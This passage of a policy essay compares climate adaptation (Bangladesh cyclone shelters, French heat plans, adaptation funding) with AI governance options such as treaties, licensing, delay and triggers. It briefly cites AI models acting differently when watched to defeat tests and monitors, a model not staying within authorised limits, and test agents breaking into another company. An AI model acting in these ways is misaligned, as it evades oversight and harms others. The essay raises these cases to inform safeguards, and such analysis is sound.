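Better record-keeping may account for some of this. Formetta and Feyen based their rates on the median event of each kind in each year, and the database gained about 17 more events every year. Suppose three storms killed 5, 3 and 1 per 10,000 people, so the median is 3. If better records add two small storms that killed nobody, the median drops to 1, though people are no safer. A median also barely reflects the worst disasters, which cause most of the deaths. According to *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones*, two storms caused more than two thirds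 of all cyclone deaths between 1980 and 2009.

Total deaths in the Munich Re data showed no significant trend. The world's population grew by about two thirds over the period, so if deaths stayed level, the risk per person fell by about 40%. This more cautious estimate is still a large improvement. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* reports a World Meteorological Organization finding that deaths fell almost threefold between 1970 and 2019, but that count begins in the year of the deadliest cyclone on record.

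### Three cyclones in Bangladesh

That cyclone, Bhola, struck what is now Bangladesh. Two storms of roughly similar strength have hit the country since and killed far fewer people.

| Cyclone | Deaths | Protection at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000 to 500,000 | A small number of shelters, built after storms in 1960 and 1961 |
| Gorky, 1991 | About 139,000 | Warnings went out, but there were too few shelters and many flooded |
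| Sidr, 2007 | 3,400 to 4,200 | About 1,500 shelters, radar and satellite tracking, and thousands of volunteers |

After the Bhola cyclone, the Red Crescent and the government set up a Cyclone Preparedness Programme, whose volunteers carry official warnings to villages by megaphone. When Cyclone Gorky arrived in 1991, the programme's warnings reached the coast. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* (Alam, 2026) explains that many people did not evacuate because they distrusted the warnings, feared that thieves would rob their homes, or had no shelter to go to. Flooding left only two in every five shelters usable.

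The government then began building its offices in exposed areas with two storeys, so that people could take refuge upstairs. *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, by Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, reports that by 2007 each shelter could hold up to 5,000 people and radar stations supplied weather updates every minute. Workers had also built about 4,000 kilometres of coastal embankments and replanted mangrove forests, which weaken the surge of seawater that a cyclone drives ashore.

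Luck also helped in 2007. *Why relatively fewer people died* (Paul, 2009) attributes part of the difference in deaths between Gorky and Sidr to how long the storm and its surge lasted, and to when and where it made landfall. The defenses haven't faced an equally strong storm since. Cyclone Amphan killed about 20 people in Bangladesh in 2020 and Mora killed six in 2017, but Mora was only a Category 1 storm, the weakest hurricane category. Many people still stay home when officials tell them to leave.

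### Policy or wealth?

Bangladesh also became richer between 1991 and 2007, when income per person rose by roughly 60%. If deaths were inversely proportional to income, that growth would have reduced Gorky's toll from 139,000 to about 87,000, still far above Sidr's 4,200. Wealth is an even worse explanation for the toll in 1994, when a cyclone of similar strength followed almost the same path as Gorky and killed about 350 people, because the country had hardly grown richer in three years. But people remembered 1991, which probably made them more willing to evacuate.

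A comparison with Myanmar also suggests that policy mattered. Myanmar was roughly as poor as Bangladesh, but Cyclone Nargis killed more than 140,000 people there in May 2008, six months after Sidr. Foreign forecasters had given several days' warning, but the authorities passed it on badly, and Haque and colleagues found no published information about cyclone shelters there.

The effects of income and policy are hard to separate completely, because richer people can buy radios and build with brick, and both reduce cyclone deaths. PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* credits Bangladesh's progress to better education, health and sanitation and to falling poverty, as well as to shelters. Richer governments can also afford better defenses, which is how Formetta and Feyen explain the lower death rates they found in richer countries. Haque and colleagues admit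 that nobody has measured how many lives shelters, embankments and awareness campaigns each saved. Policy probably accounts for most of the fall in Bangladesh's cyclone deaths that differences between the storms don't explain, but researchers cannot say what percentage.

Wealth does not guarantee protection from disasters. Floods killed at least 180 people in Germany in July 2021 after officials were slow to warn them, according to Dialogue Earth's *How Bangladesh is beating the odds on climate disaster deaths*. *The Impact of Climate-Change-Related Disasters on Africa's Economic Growth, Agriculture, and Conflicts* found that African countries with effective governments have far fewer disaster deaths, while foreign aid has only a small effect.

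France is a useful test of adaptation without a large rise in income, because it was already rich. After a heatwave in August 2003 killed about 15,000 people there, the government set up a national plan with graded warnings and checks on elderly people living alone. *Quantifying the contributions of climate change and adaptation to mortality* estimates how many people the same weather pattern would kill with and without the changes France has made since.

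| | In 2003 | With 1.5°C of global warming | With 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As vulnerable as before 2003 | About 15,000 | 26,842 | 39,707 |
| As well adapted as after 2003 | 3,936 | 6,192 | 8,164 |

In the modelling, adaptation cuts the deaths by roughly three quarters at each level of warming. That adaptation includes the government's plan and anything else that made people less sensitive to heat, such as air conditioning. Warming still offsets part of the gain. Even with the adaptation, daily deaths at the peak of such a heatwave would be 38% above average in a world 1.5°C warmer.

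Adaptation elsewhere in Europe may not keep up with warming. *Estimating future heat-related and cold-related mortality under climate change* covers 854 European cities and finds that, if emissions stay high, deaths from extreme temperatures would rise even if people's risk from heat were halved. Spain has roughly halved that risk over the last few decades, and Germany has reduced it by less.

### The money

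Most of the countries with the greatest need for adaptation can't afford it. UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* estimates that developing countries will need $310 billion a year by 2035, or $365 billion based on their own plans. They received $26 billion in international public funding in 2023, down from $28 billion the year before. On current trends, governments would miss their 2021 goal of doubling this funding between 2019 and 2025.

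UN Geneva's *'Yawning gap' remains between climate adaptation funds and funding pledges* (2025) summarises this by saying that developing countries receive less than a tenth of what they need. That somewhat exaggerates the gap, because it compares needs in 2035 with funding in 2023 and leaves out what these countries spend themselves. But international funding would still have to grow many times over to meet those needs, and it was shrinking.

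### Soft and hard limits

The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) distinguishes two kinds of limit to adaptation. At a soft limit, effective measures exist or could exist, but people can't currently get them, often because they lack money or a capable government. At a hard limit, no adaptation would prevent intolerable harm. A farmer who can't afford to raise her house above the floods has reached a soft limit, which a grant would overcome.

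Coral reefs are the standard example of a hard limit. When the water gets too warm, corals expel the algae that feed them, and we have no way to cool the ocean. The IPCC's 2018 report projected that 70 to 90% of warm-water reefs would disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99% at 2°C. Current policies imply warming well above 2°C. In 2022 the IPCC concluded that some ecosystems, including certain reefs, coastal wetlands and rainforests, had already reached hard limits.

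For people, the same danger can be a soft limit in one place and a hard one in another. The body cools itself by sweating, but sweat evaporates too slowly when the air is very hot and humid. Beyond a certain point, even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water will overheat. Air conditioning solves this for office workers who can pay for it, but it doesn't help farm labourers who work outdoors, or the livestock and crops.

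Some losses are permanent. The Bramble Cay melomys, a small rodent, lived only on one low island off Australia and became extinct after the sea repeatedly flooded the island. A treaty in force since 2024 lets 280 citizens of Tuvalu, a Pacific country of low coral islands, move to Australia each year. Moving may save all of Tuvalu's people, but it can't preserve the islands or their way of life there.

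### Defenses that backfire

Adaptation can also leave people worse off, which researchers call maladaptation. The embankments that protect Bangladesh from storm surges are an example. *Flood risk of natural and embanked landscapes on the Ganges–Brahmaputra tidal delta plain* (Auerbach et al., 2015) reports that islands enclosed by embankments in the 1960s had since lost 1 to 1.5 metres of height, while the neighbouring mangrove forest had stayed fairly stable. Tides normally spread mud over the land and build it up, but the embankments keep the mud out. When Cyclone Aila broke through the embankments in 2009, some of the sunken land flooded with every high tide for up to two years.

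Flood walls can also attract people to dangerous places. In 2008, the climate policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr. pointed out that building the strongest possible defenses around New Orleans would encourage much more development in a vulnerable city. If a wall halves the chance of a flood but the number of people behind it triples, the expected number of people flooded rises by half.

Planners often can't know which defenses they will need. *Adaptation to Global Warming* (2010) argues that climate forecasts for individual regions were too poor to show what people would have to adapt to, or whether adapting would cost more than cutting emissions. It concludes that governments should both adapt and cut emissions.

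### Adaptation as surrender

For years, many environmentalists preferred not to discuss adaptation. In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, Al Gore, soon to be US vice president, called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness" and an "arrogant faith in our ability to react in time". According to Larson's *The Adaptation Generation*, Gore worried that talk of adaptation would reassure people and excuse delay. Environmental groups shared this fear, and some thought that planning for a warmer world meant giving up on preventing it.

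By 2007 the taboo on adaptation was weakening. In *Climate change 2007*, a commentary in *Nature*, Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) gave three reasons: emission cuts take decades to affect the climate, people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, and poor countries were asking for help. They also objected that the UN climate treaty treated adaptation only as a response to man-made warming. In the Philippines, officials had begun to plan for sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year but overlooked groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. A fund that pays only for the effects of warming would address the smaller part of that flood risk.

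Gore also changed his mind. In 2008 he told *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention", but that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. Pielke (2008), in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, welcomed this but predicted that adaptation would stay underfunded as long as governments saw it as the penalty for failing to cut emissions. The taboo on adaptation may have contributed to today's funding gap, though rich countries also underfund much foreign aid that was never taboo.

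### Does adaptation weaken support for cutting emissions?

Experiments have given little support to Gore's original fear. *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico and colleagues, 2015) found no sign that reading about adaptation made people less willing to support emission cuts. In *Impacts of adaptation and responsibility framings on attitudes towards climate change mitigation* (Howell, Capstick and Whitmarsh, 2016), 800 people in Britain read a text about either adaptation or mitigation. On average, which text they read made no difference to their attitudes to mitigation. Adaptation seemed to engage people who had been unconcerned about the climate, while mitigation appealed more to those already worried.

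In *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014) found the opposite of what Gore feared. Thinking about a sea wall for one's own town may make the danger seem more real. Surveys also tend to show that people who favour adaptation favour mitigation too, although this could just be because both appeal to people who worry about the climate.

These studies measure what people say soon after reading a short text. They can't show how voters would behave after living safely behind a sea wall for 20 years, or how a finance minister would divide a fixed budget.

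Governments may also have a rational reason to cut emissions less once they have adapted. In the French estimates, 2°C of warming adds nearly 25,000 deaths to a severe heatwave if people are as vulnerable as they were before 2003, but only about 4,200 if they have adapted. Once people have adapted, preventing this warming would therefore save less than a fifth as many lives in such a heatwave. A government that considered only heat deaths at home would then have much less reason to pay for emission cuts. Adaptation does not weaken the case for cutting emissions to protect coral reefs and low-lying islands, because no adaptation can save them.

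## How far do the climate lessons apply to AI?

The climate record supports four broad findings: agreements without penalties only weakly constrain countries, combined measures usually do better than single ones, cheap substitutes made large emissions cuts possible, and adaptation reduced deaths from familiar hazards. Each is useful for AI only if the conditions that made it true also hold for AI, and they may not. For example, sea walls save lives partly because the sea doesn't search for gaps in them, whereas criminals look for weaknesses such as a hospital's outdated software.

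### The case for the comparison

Newman wrote *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* soon after the 2023 call for a six-month pause. He argues that climate change and AI risk have a similar structure. In each, many different harms come from one source, either greenhouse gas or growing AI capability. Many parties contribute, and the first remedies people thought of, such as drastically cutting energy use or halting AI development, were very burdensome.

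Newman therefore recommends patience. He thinks campaigners should get to know politicians, win small victories, build organisations that can write good policy, and wait for technical advances to make stricter laws acceptable. His main example is the 2022 American clean energy subsidy law, which drew on years of work by policy groups. Congress has since cut those subsidies sharply, so patient work doesn't guarantee a lasting law. Newman also concedes that AI will probably change faster than the climate, and that governments will have to slow AI down if safety work can't keep up.

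In a 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, an energy transition researcher calls AI "climate change on steroids". Both risks are global and perhaps irreversible, but an AI catastrophe could come within years. The researcher uses Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies a strong response. That argument is about how much to spend on avoiding a disaster, and it could support either resilience or a pause.

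Local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of American data center investment. The researcher advises developers to offer communities jobs and tax revenue, as some solar companies do. The researcher also suggests that governments put part of any enormous AI profits into a permanent fund, as Alaska and Norway do with oil revenue, and plan early for workers who lose their jobs. These lessons transfer well because they concern slow social harms, which leave time to identify and compensate the people harmed.

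*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also recommends borrowing from climate policy, because AI systems increasingly show feedback loops and cascading effects. But these parallels alone don't show what AI policymakers should do differently. For example, knowing that both risks are global and uncertain doesn't help a legislator choose between mandatory testing and a pause. It is more useful to check whether the conditions behind each climate finding also hold for AI.

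### Agreements and penalties

Climate agreements without penalties do little to constrain countries, because each country gains by letting the others make the cuts. The temptation is stronger for AI developers, because a developer with a better model takes customers from companies that waited, while a country that burns more coal doesn't usually take much from its neighbours' economies. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to stop in cases where it has no significant lead fits this pattern.

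Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, finds that AI diplomacy nevertheless most resembles the climate regime, with broad common goals, wide national discretion and little enforcement. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* attributes weak AI governance partly to the same failure of collective action that the climate crisis exposed.

Countries could find restraint easier with AI than with emissions, because a country that lost control of its own model might be among the first to suffer. A country's emissions do most of their damage elsewhere, so cutting them mainly benefits other people. A government that thinks the danger from losing control of its model is large has a selfish reason to hold back, as in Roussel and colleagues' game. Only a penalty or a payment will persuade a government that thinks the danger is small.

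*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol partly to a clear scientific consensus, which AI still lacks. The treaty also threatened to cut off trade, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be cutting off the supply of advanced chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate their frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and restrict chip supplies to countries that stayed out. Like the Montreal Protocol, it combines a reward with a penalty. The penalty would put the most pressure on countries that import their chips. It would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, and its effect on China would weaken as Chinese chipmakers improved.

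A treaty is also easier to negotiate when few parties matter. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), by a climate campaigner, contrasts the billions of emitters in climate with a handful of frontier companies and perhaps a dozen or two important states in AI. But *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) counts universities, governments and open-source communities as well as companies, and concludes that coordination on AI is harder than it was for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

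Both can be right, because only a few companies can build the next frontier model, but many people can reproduce it soon afterward. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in five years. An agreement among a few developers could therefore delay a new capability, but it couldn't keep others from acquiring it for long.

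Penalties also require a way to detect violations. Scientists detected banned CFCs in the air, and governments can estimate carbon emissions from fuel use. Newman notes that nobody can measure AI capabilities and risks as objectively as warming. Training a model also leaves few signs outside the data center apart from its demand for electricity and cooling. Hatz reports that one study concluded inspectors might be able to detect violations if they focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were being used for. The lesson about penalties therefore applies to AI, but a treaty would need intrusive inspections before its penalties had much effect.

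### Can several measures cover each other's gaps?

Climate measures often work better together because each covers a gap left by another. For example, a ban on new oil boilers doesn't affect existing ones, but a fuel tax does. AI policies have similar gaps. A licence binds a developer but not someone who steals its model, while DNA screening can stop the thief from buying dangerous sequences whichever model they use.

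No AI policy works quite like a carbon price, which was part of most of the effective climate policy mixes. A carbon tax discourages every tonne of emissions, and the regulator doesn't need to know how each factory will cut them. A tax on computing power would be much cruder, since a harmless training run can use as many chips as a dangerous one. Liability comes closer because it charges companies for the harm they cause, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

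Combined safeguards can also fail together. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If any attack that beats one also beats the others, one in ten gets through. Insulation and fuel taxes rarely fail for the same reason, but a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being watched could defeat tests, monitoring and audits all at once.

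In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, the legal scholars Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener call a risk "reactive" if a technology or its operators may respond to regulation, for instance by evading it. People have reacted to climate policy, as French drivers did to a planned fuel tax rise, but the atmosphere doesn't respond to a tax. With AI, both people and the system itself may react to regulation.

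The advice to combine prevention with adaptation suits misuse, because some attackers will get around any licence and adaptation can limit what they do next. The combination offers less protection against an AI system that can also get around the adaptation measures.

Newman also expects a mixture of policies, though for political reasons. Carbon pricing proved hard to enact, so governments relied on a patchwork of standards, subsidies and research grants, and he thinks AI safety may develop the same way. The evidence for such a patchwork is much weaker in AI, because researchers lack the decades of policy and the agreed measure of harm that Stechemesser and colleagues had. Combining measures is a sensible approach for AI, but nobody has yet shown how well it works.

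### The missing substitute

Solar panels can replace coal with little loss to the customer because they produce the same electricity. Newman doubts that safe AI will ever beat unsafe AI on price and performance. In AI, the same ability is often both useful and dangerous, such as finding flaws in software.

Newman's view is a little too pessimistic. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold already do some valuable work without the abilities that worry people most. A model that is less likely to cause ordinary accidents is also often a better product. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, which would put off many customers as well as regulators.

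Customers have much less reason to pay extra to prevent a loss of control that would harm everyone. Governments could fund research on preventing it, as Germany supported solar power. Solar panel makers could see their costs fall with each batch, but nobody has a comparable measure of progress in controlling AI. Better safety methods could even increase the danger. Hatz describes a model in which investment in safety encourages rivals to deploy immature systems sooner.

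*Is AI safety the new climate change?* argues that a lack of political will hinders progress on both problems more than a lack of technical solutions does. That is now largely true of electricity, but it wasn't in 1975, when solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they did when Newman wrote. Whether it is true of AI depends on the danger. Governments already know how to require DNA screening or better protection for model weights, but they can't require a method of controlling superintelligence because nobody has found one.

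The lack of a substitute for AI weakens both strategies. During a long pause, people would have to do without some of AI's benefits. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, which made restraint easier to argue for. Newman thinks AI safety will cost very little compared with rebuilding the energy system, but he leaves out these lost benefits. Gradual policy is weaker too, because no trend comparable to the spread of cheap solar power is making dangerous AI obsolete.

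### Adapting to a hazard that changes

Bangladesh had 37 years between cyclones Bhola and Sidr to improve its defenses. Storms kept hitting the same coast, usually with some warning, and engineers could learn from past surges what to prepare for. AI-enabled fraud and many cyberattacks are partly similar. They are frequent and society can survive them, so banks and software companies can learn from each one.

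Unlike cyclones, attackers choose their targets. Shelters in 95% of the villages on a coast will usually protect most of the people in a cyclone's path, but if 95% of hospitals have good security, criminals can attack the other 5%. Attackers also change their methods once a defense works. The measured lag between the best models and open-weight ones is only months, so many defenses can't be built in time if work starts after a capability appears. The most useful defenses are quick to install or, like cleaner indoor air, work against a whole class of attack.

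Disasters have also done more to improve countries' defenses than to bring about emission cuts. *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls a common belief among climate campaigners that a big enough crisis would bring action. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to nothing in proportion to the problem. Yet Bangladesh and France greatly improved their defenses after terrible disasters, probably because a country keeps most of the benefit of a shelter but shares the benefit of an emission cut with everyone. The response to the attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern. OpenAI strengthened its own safeguards, but by the beginning of December Congress had passed no law to restrain frontier developers. This is discouraging for people who hope that a frightening incident will lead to a pause.

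A society cannot learn from a disaster that nobody survives. Newman considers this a major difference between AI and climate change, because he sees no plausible way for climate change to kill everyone. He believes AI could cross a threshold beyond which humans can no longer control it. Since nobody knows where that threshold is, he thinks any specific limit on AI will be arbitrary.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, suggests that AI risk may have no single threshold. Many people came to see the 1.5°C climate target as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. Whether AI has such a threshold matters for policy. If the danger rises smoothly, a limit set slightly too high allows slightly more harm and regulators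 can lower it, but if the danger jumps at some point, a limit set just above that point may be no better than none.

The IPCC's distinction between soft and hard limits to adaptation is also useful for AI. A hospital that can't afford a security team has reached a soft limit, which money can overcome. Defenders would reach a hard limit if an AI system could find weaknesses faster than people and their tools could repair them. Nobody knows whether or when developers will build such a system.

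### Which differences favour which strategy?

| | Climate change | Frontier AI | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Harm builds over decades | New dangers can appear within months | Pacing, and defenses built in advance |
| Sources | Billions of emitters | Few frontier developers and chip makers, but many users of open-weight models | Prevention at the frontier, resilience behind it |
| Measurement | People can measure or estimate emissions | Inspectors can count chips but can't easily see what they are training | Resilience |
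| Reaction | Only people react to policy | Attackers adapt, and AI systems may too | Resilience against people; prevention against systems that could outmatch the defenders |
| Learning from failure | Most damage is gradual, though some is permanent | Accidents teach, but the first loss of control may be final | Incremental regulation for accidents, prevention for loss of control |
| Substitutes | Clean energy can replace much fossil fuel | Narrow models can replace only some uses | Resilience, because a long halt costs more |

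Which strategy is better depends on how much weight each row deserves, so counting the rows doesn't settle the question. Somebody who thinks an irreversible loss of control is likely will give the fifth row more weight than all the others together, while somebody who mainly fears fraud and cyberattacks will care more about the number of users and the difficulty of measuring what they do.

### Nuclear weapons and aviation

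Newman suggests that nuclear nonproliferation may be a better model than climate policy where no safe substitute exists. The nuclear case is also closer to AI because a single failure could be severe and because both technologies depend on a scarce input, uranium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI.

AI resembles nuclear technology less once somebody has built the model. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply after their weights are released. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished system and needs only computers to run it, while one who copies a bomb design still has to find uranium. Hatz notes that chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

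Nuclear history still offers political lessons for AI. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and according to one study in Hatz's review of 43 works, Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same study argues that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. China is likely to treat an AI agreement that freezes an American lead as the Soviet Union treated the Baruch Plan. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement partly avoids this problem by giving both the United States and China a veto, but the two governments don't yet share a view of the danger, and no AI event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima has led them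 to one.

Another study that Hatz reviews concerns the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Soviet spies obtained some of its secrets despite heavy security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that the leading AI developer can't count on a long head start to finish its safety research. His conclusion is a reason to do that research early, and it undermines any plan to race ahead and then slow down just before the dangerous stage.

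Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison is useful even where it fits badly. It provides a vocabulary for strategic problems, shows what not to copy and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. She doesn't treat it as a template, and many of the works she reviews conclude that simply copying the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work for AI.

Aviation offers a better model for accidents. According to Schiff, experts at the International Civil Aviation Organization help set common standards, authorities in more than 190 countries enforce them, and the organisation audits their enforcement. Independent testing and shared incident reports could work in a similar way for AI. Countries can penalise an unsafe airline simply by refusing to let it land, but a foreign AI model can reach their citizens over the internet.

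Aviation regulators can learn from crashes because no crash threatens society as a whole and their standards mostly stay in place for years. Neither is true of the most dangerous AI. Testing is also safer in aviation, because an aircraft waiting for its safety certificate can't leave the hangar by itself. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke into another company while OpenAI was still testing them.

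## Can resilience and prevention be pursued together?

A government could use resilience against harms that people can learn from and prevention against those they might not survive. For example, it could pay for repairs to hospital software while limiting who may train the largest models. Some measures help with both strategies, but others reduce one risk by increasing another.

### Measures that help under every view

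Someone who thinks AI resembles electricity and someone who fears extinction both have reasons to want the measures in this table.

| Measure | Use if AI stays manageable | Use if developers could lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Hospitals and banks learn which faults to fix | Regulators hear early about models that act against their developers' intentions |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can expose products they know to be faulty | Employees can report dangerous work on models that outsiders have never seen |
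| Outside testing | Customers can compare products | Governments have evidence for stopping a model |
| Expertise in government | Officials can write narrow rules and drop useless ones | Officials can judge a developer's argument that its training is safe |

The Federation of American Scientists treats government expertise as the foundation for its other recommendations, because agencies need to evaluate claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. An agency with no engineers may not recognise which incident reports are alarming.

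Outside testing is more useful if it continues between releases. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for detecting misaligned AI than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. A release test would have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face.

These measures also have drawbacks. An incident report can teach attackers a new method, and a poor test can create false confidence. Agencies can limit the first problem by keeping details confidential and publishing only industry totals, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests for some data on automated research. The four measures prepare a government to act by giving it information, but they don't restrain anyone by themselves.

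### Open weights and licences

A hospital's technicians can use an open-weight model to search their own software for flaws without sending patient records to an AI company or asking its permission. But criminals can download the same model and remove its safeguards.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights saves defenders 30 units a year and adds 20 units a year to the damage from attacks, for a net gain of 10. After two years, someone finds a way to retrain the model for much more effective attacks, and the added damage rises to 50. Because the weights are public, society then loses 20 a year until defenses improve, which wipes out the earlier gains in one year. If the company had only sold access online, it could have withdrawn the model, ending the gain but avoiding the losses, so keeping the weights private has option value.

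Withholding a model's weights becomes less valuable as other developers catch up. If a rival has already published an equivalent model, withholding them protects almost nobody and deprives defenders of a useful tool. A reasonable compromise is to give defenders online access first, then publish the weights once defenders have made their repairs or equivalent models are available. This works for software flaws, which people can fix, but it is much less suitable for a model that helps people make biological weapons, because vaccines and cleaner air take years to provide.

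Licensing limits access, but it also concentrates power. An agency that licenses only five developers can inspect them all, but it protects them from new competitors. They can then charge more, and they have a reason to lobby for requirements that only they can meet. Automating AI research could concentrate power further. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI replaces most researchers, a handful of people might decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities, with few checks on them. Fewer employees would also be left to blow the whistle.

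Legislators can reduce the concentration of power by licensing only the largest training runs, publishing the criteria, allowing appeals to a court and requiring licensed companies to sell access on equal terms. They can't eliminate it, because a licence that anyone could get would not limit access. The concentration of power is probably the greater harm if ordinary defenses can cope with a capability, but if the capability could let a small group kill millions of people, a few closely watched companies are probably safer than many unwatched ones.

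### Making delay useful

Delaying a model's release gives defenders more time to adapt, but this protects people only if defenders use that time. If power companies wait until the release to start replacing vulnerable equipment, the delay only postpones the danger. A regulator that orders a delay should therefore also decide who will get early access, what they will repair and who will pay.

Good defenses also make a delay easier to maintain. A pause achieves little if thieves copy the most advanced model while its developer waits. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that AI research agents already have insider access to their developers' most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence future AI systems. Better security for these agents would help prevent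 both theft and loss of control.

Resilience can also make delay less of a disadvantage for a country with rivals. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the first country to build advanced AI won't necessarily benefit most from it, because accidents will offset part of the gains. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw.

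Suppose one country adopts advanced AI two years before another. Each gains 10 units of benefit a year from it, but the first country loses 4 a year to accidents, while the second, which is better prepared, loses only 1. Six years after the first country started, both have a net gain of 36, and from then on the second is ahead. The argument fails if being first brings a decisive military advantage, or if an accident in the first country destroys both.

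Jackson deliberately bases his argument on scenarios between "radical abundance" and "cataclysm". This is reasonable for studying ordinary accidents, but any strategy can look robust if the analyst leaves out the scenarios in which it would fail.

### Choosing a strategy without probabilities

Researchers at RAND, the American policy institute where Jackson works, developed robust decision making for problems where experts can't agree on probabilities. Analysts test each policy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, look for the conditions that make it fail, then revise it and test it again. They aim for a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any. Water agencies have used the method to plan for droughts that climate models can't predict precisely.

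One way to compare policies is by regret, the difference between a policy's result in a given future and the best result any available policy would have achieved in that future. The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Policy | Mild world | Severe misuse | Loss of control | Largest regret | Largest regret without the loss-of-control world |
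|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience alone | 10 | 4 | −100 | 90 | 1 |
| Pause | 2 | 3 | −10 | 8 | 8 |
| Mixture with triggers | 8 | 5 | −30 | 20 | 2 |

In the loss-of-control world, resilience alone gives −100 and a pause gives −10, so the regret from choosing resilience is 90. The pause's largest regret is only 8, in the mild world, where it gives up most of the benefits. The rule therefore selects the pause. Without the loss-of-control world, the rule selects resilience because it has the smallest regret.

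The other payoffs haven't changed. The choice depends entirely on whether the analysts include the loss-of-control world, and the rule provides no way to decide that. If they include it, it affects the choice equally whether its probability is one in three or one in a million.

Even a rough probability for the loss-of-control world would help. If the other two worlds are equally likely, the mixture has the highest expected value when that probability is between about 0.7% and 17%. Below that range resilience alone is best, and above it the pause is. So people who disagree widely about the danger could still agree on the mixture.

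If better triggers improved the mixture's result in the loss-of-control world from −30 to −17, its largest regret would be 7, and it would be preferable to the pause even under the minimax regret rule.

### What a workable trigger needs

Stock exchanges already use triggers. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading on American exchanges normally stops for 15 minutes. The exchanges calculate the fall from market prices, so they don't rely on traders to report losses. Traders know the response in advance, and trading resumes without a vote. Regulators added more curbs of this kind after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

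A trigger for AI needs the same four parts: a measurable observation, an independent measurer, a response fixed in advance, and a way to lift it. If the observation is vague, companies will dispute whether it has happened. If they measure it themselves, they have a reason to find that it hasn't. Without a fixed response, the political argument begins only once the danger has arrived. Without a way to lift the restriction, opponents will reasonably fear that it is permanent.

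### Measuring automated AI research

The automation of AI research is a difficult test for this design. Recursive self-improvement could leave people less time to respond to every other danger, but Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that automation won't arrive as one recognisable event and will happen almost entirely out of public view. Companies also disagree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some include any contribution by AI to the next model, while others include only fully autonomous work.

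Narayanan and Kapoor would probably question the need for such a trigger, because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against relying on that distinction, though one incident doesn't show that faster research is catastrophic.

The simplest measure is how much work AI does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by the companies' own accounts. Anthropic also says its Claude models "lead" 26% of its research and development, meaning they complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Neither figure shows how much faster research has become. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by developers on how much computing power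 goes to AI-directed experiments or how many improvements come from AI's own ideas.

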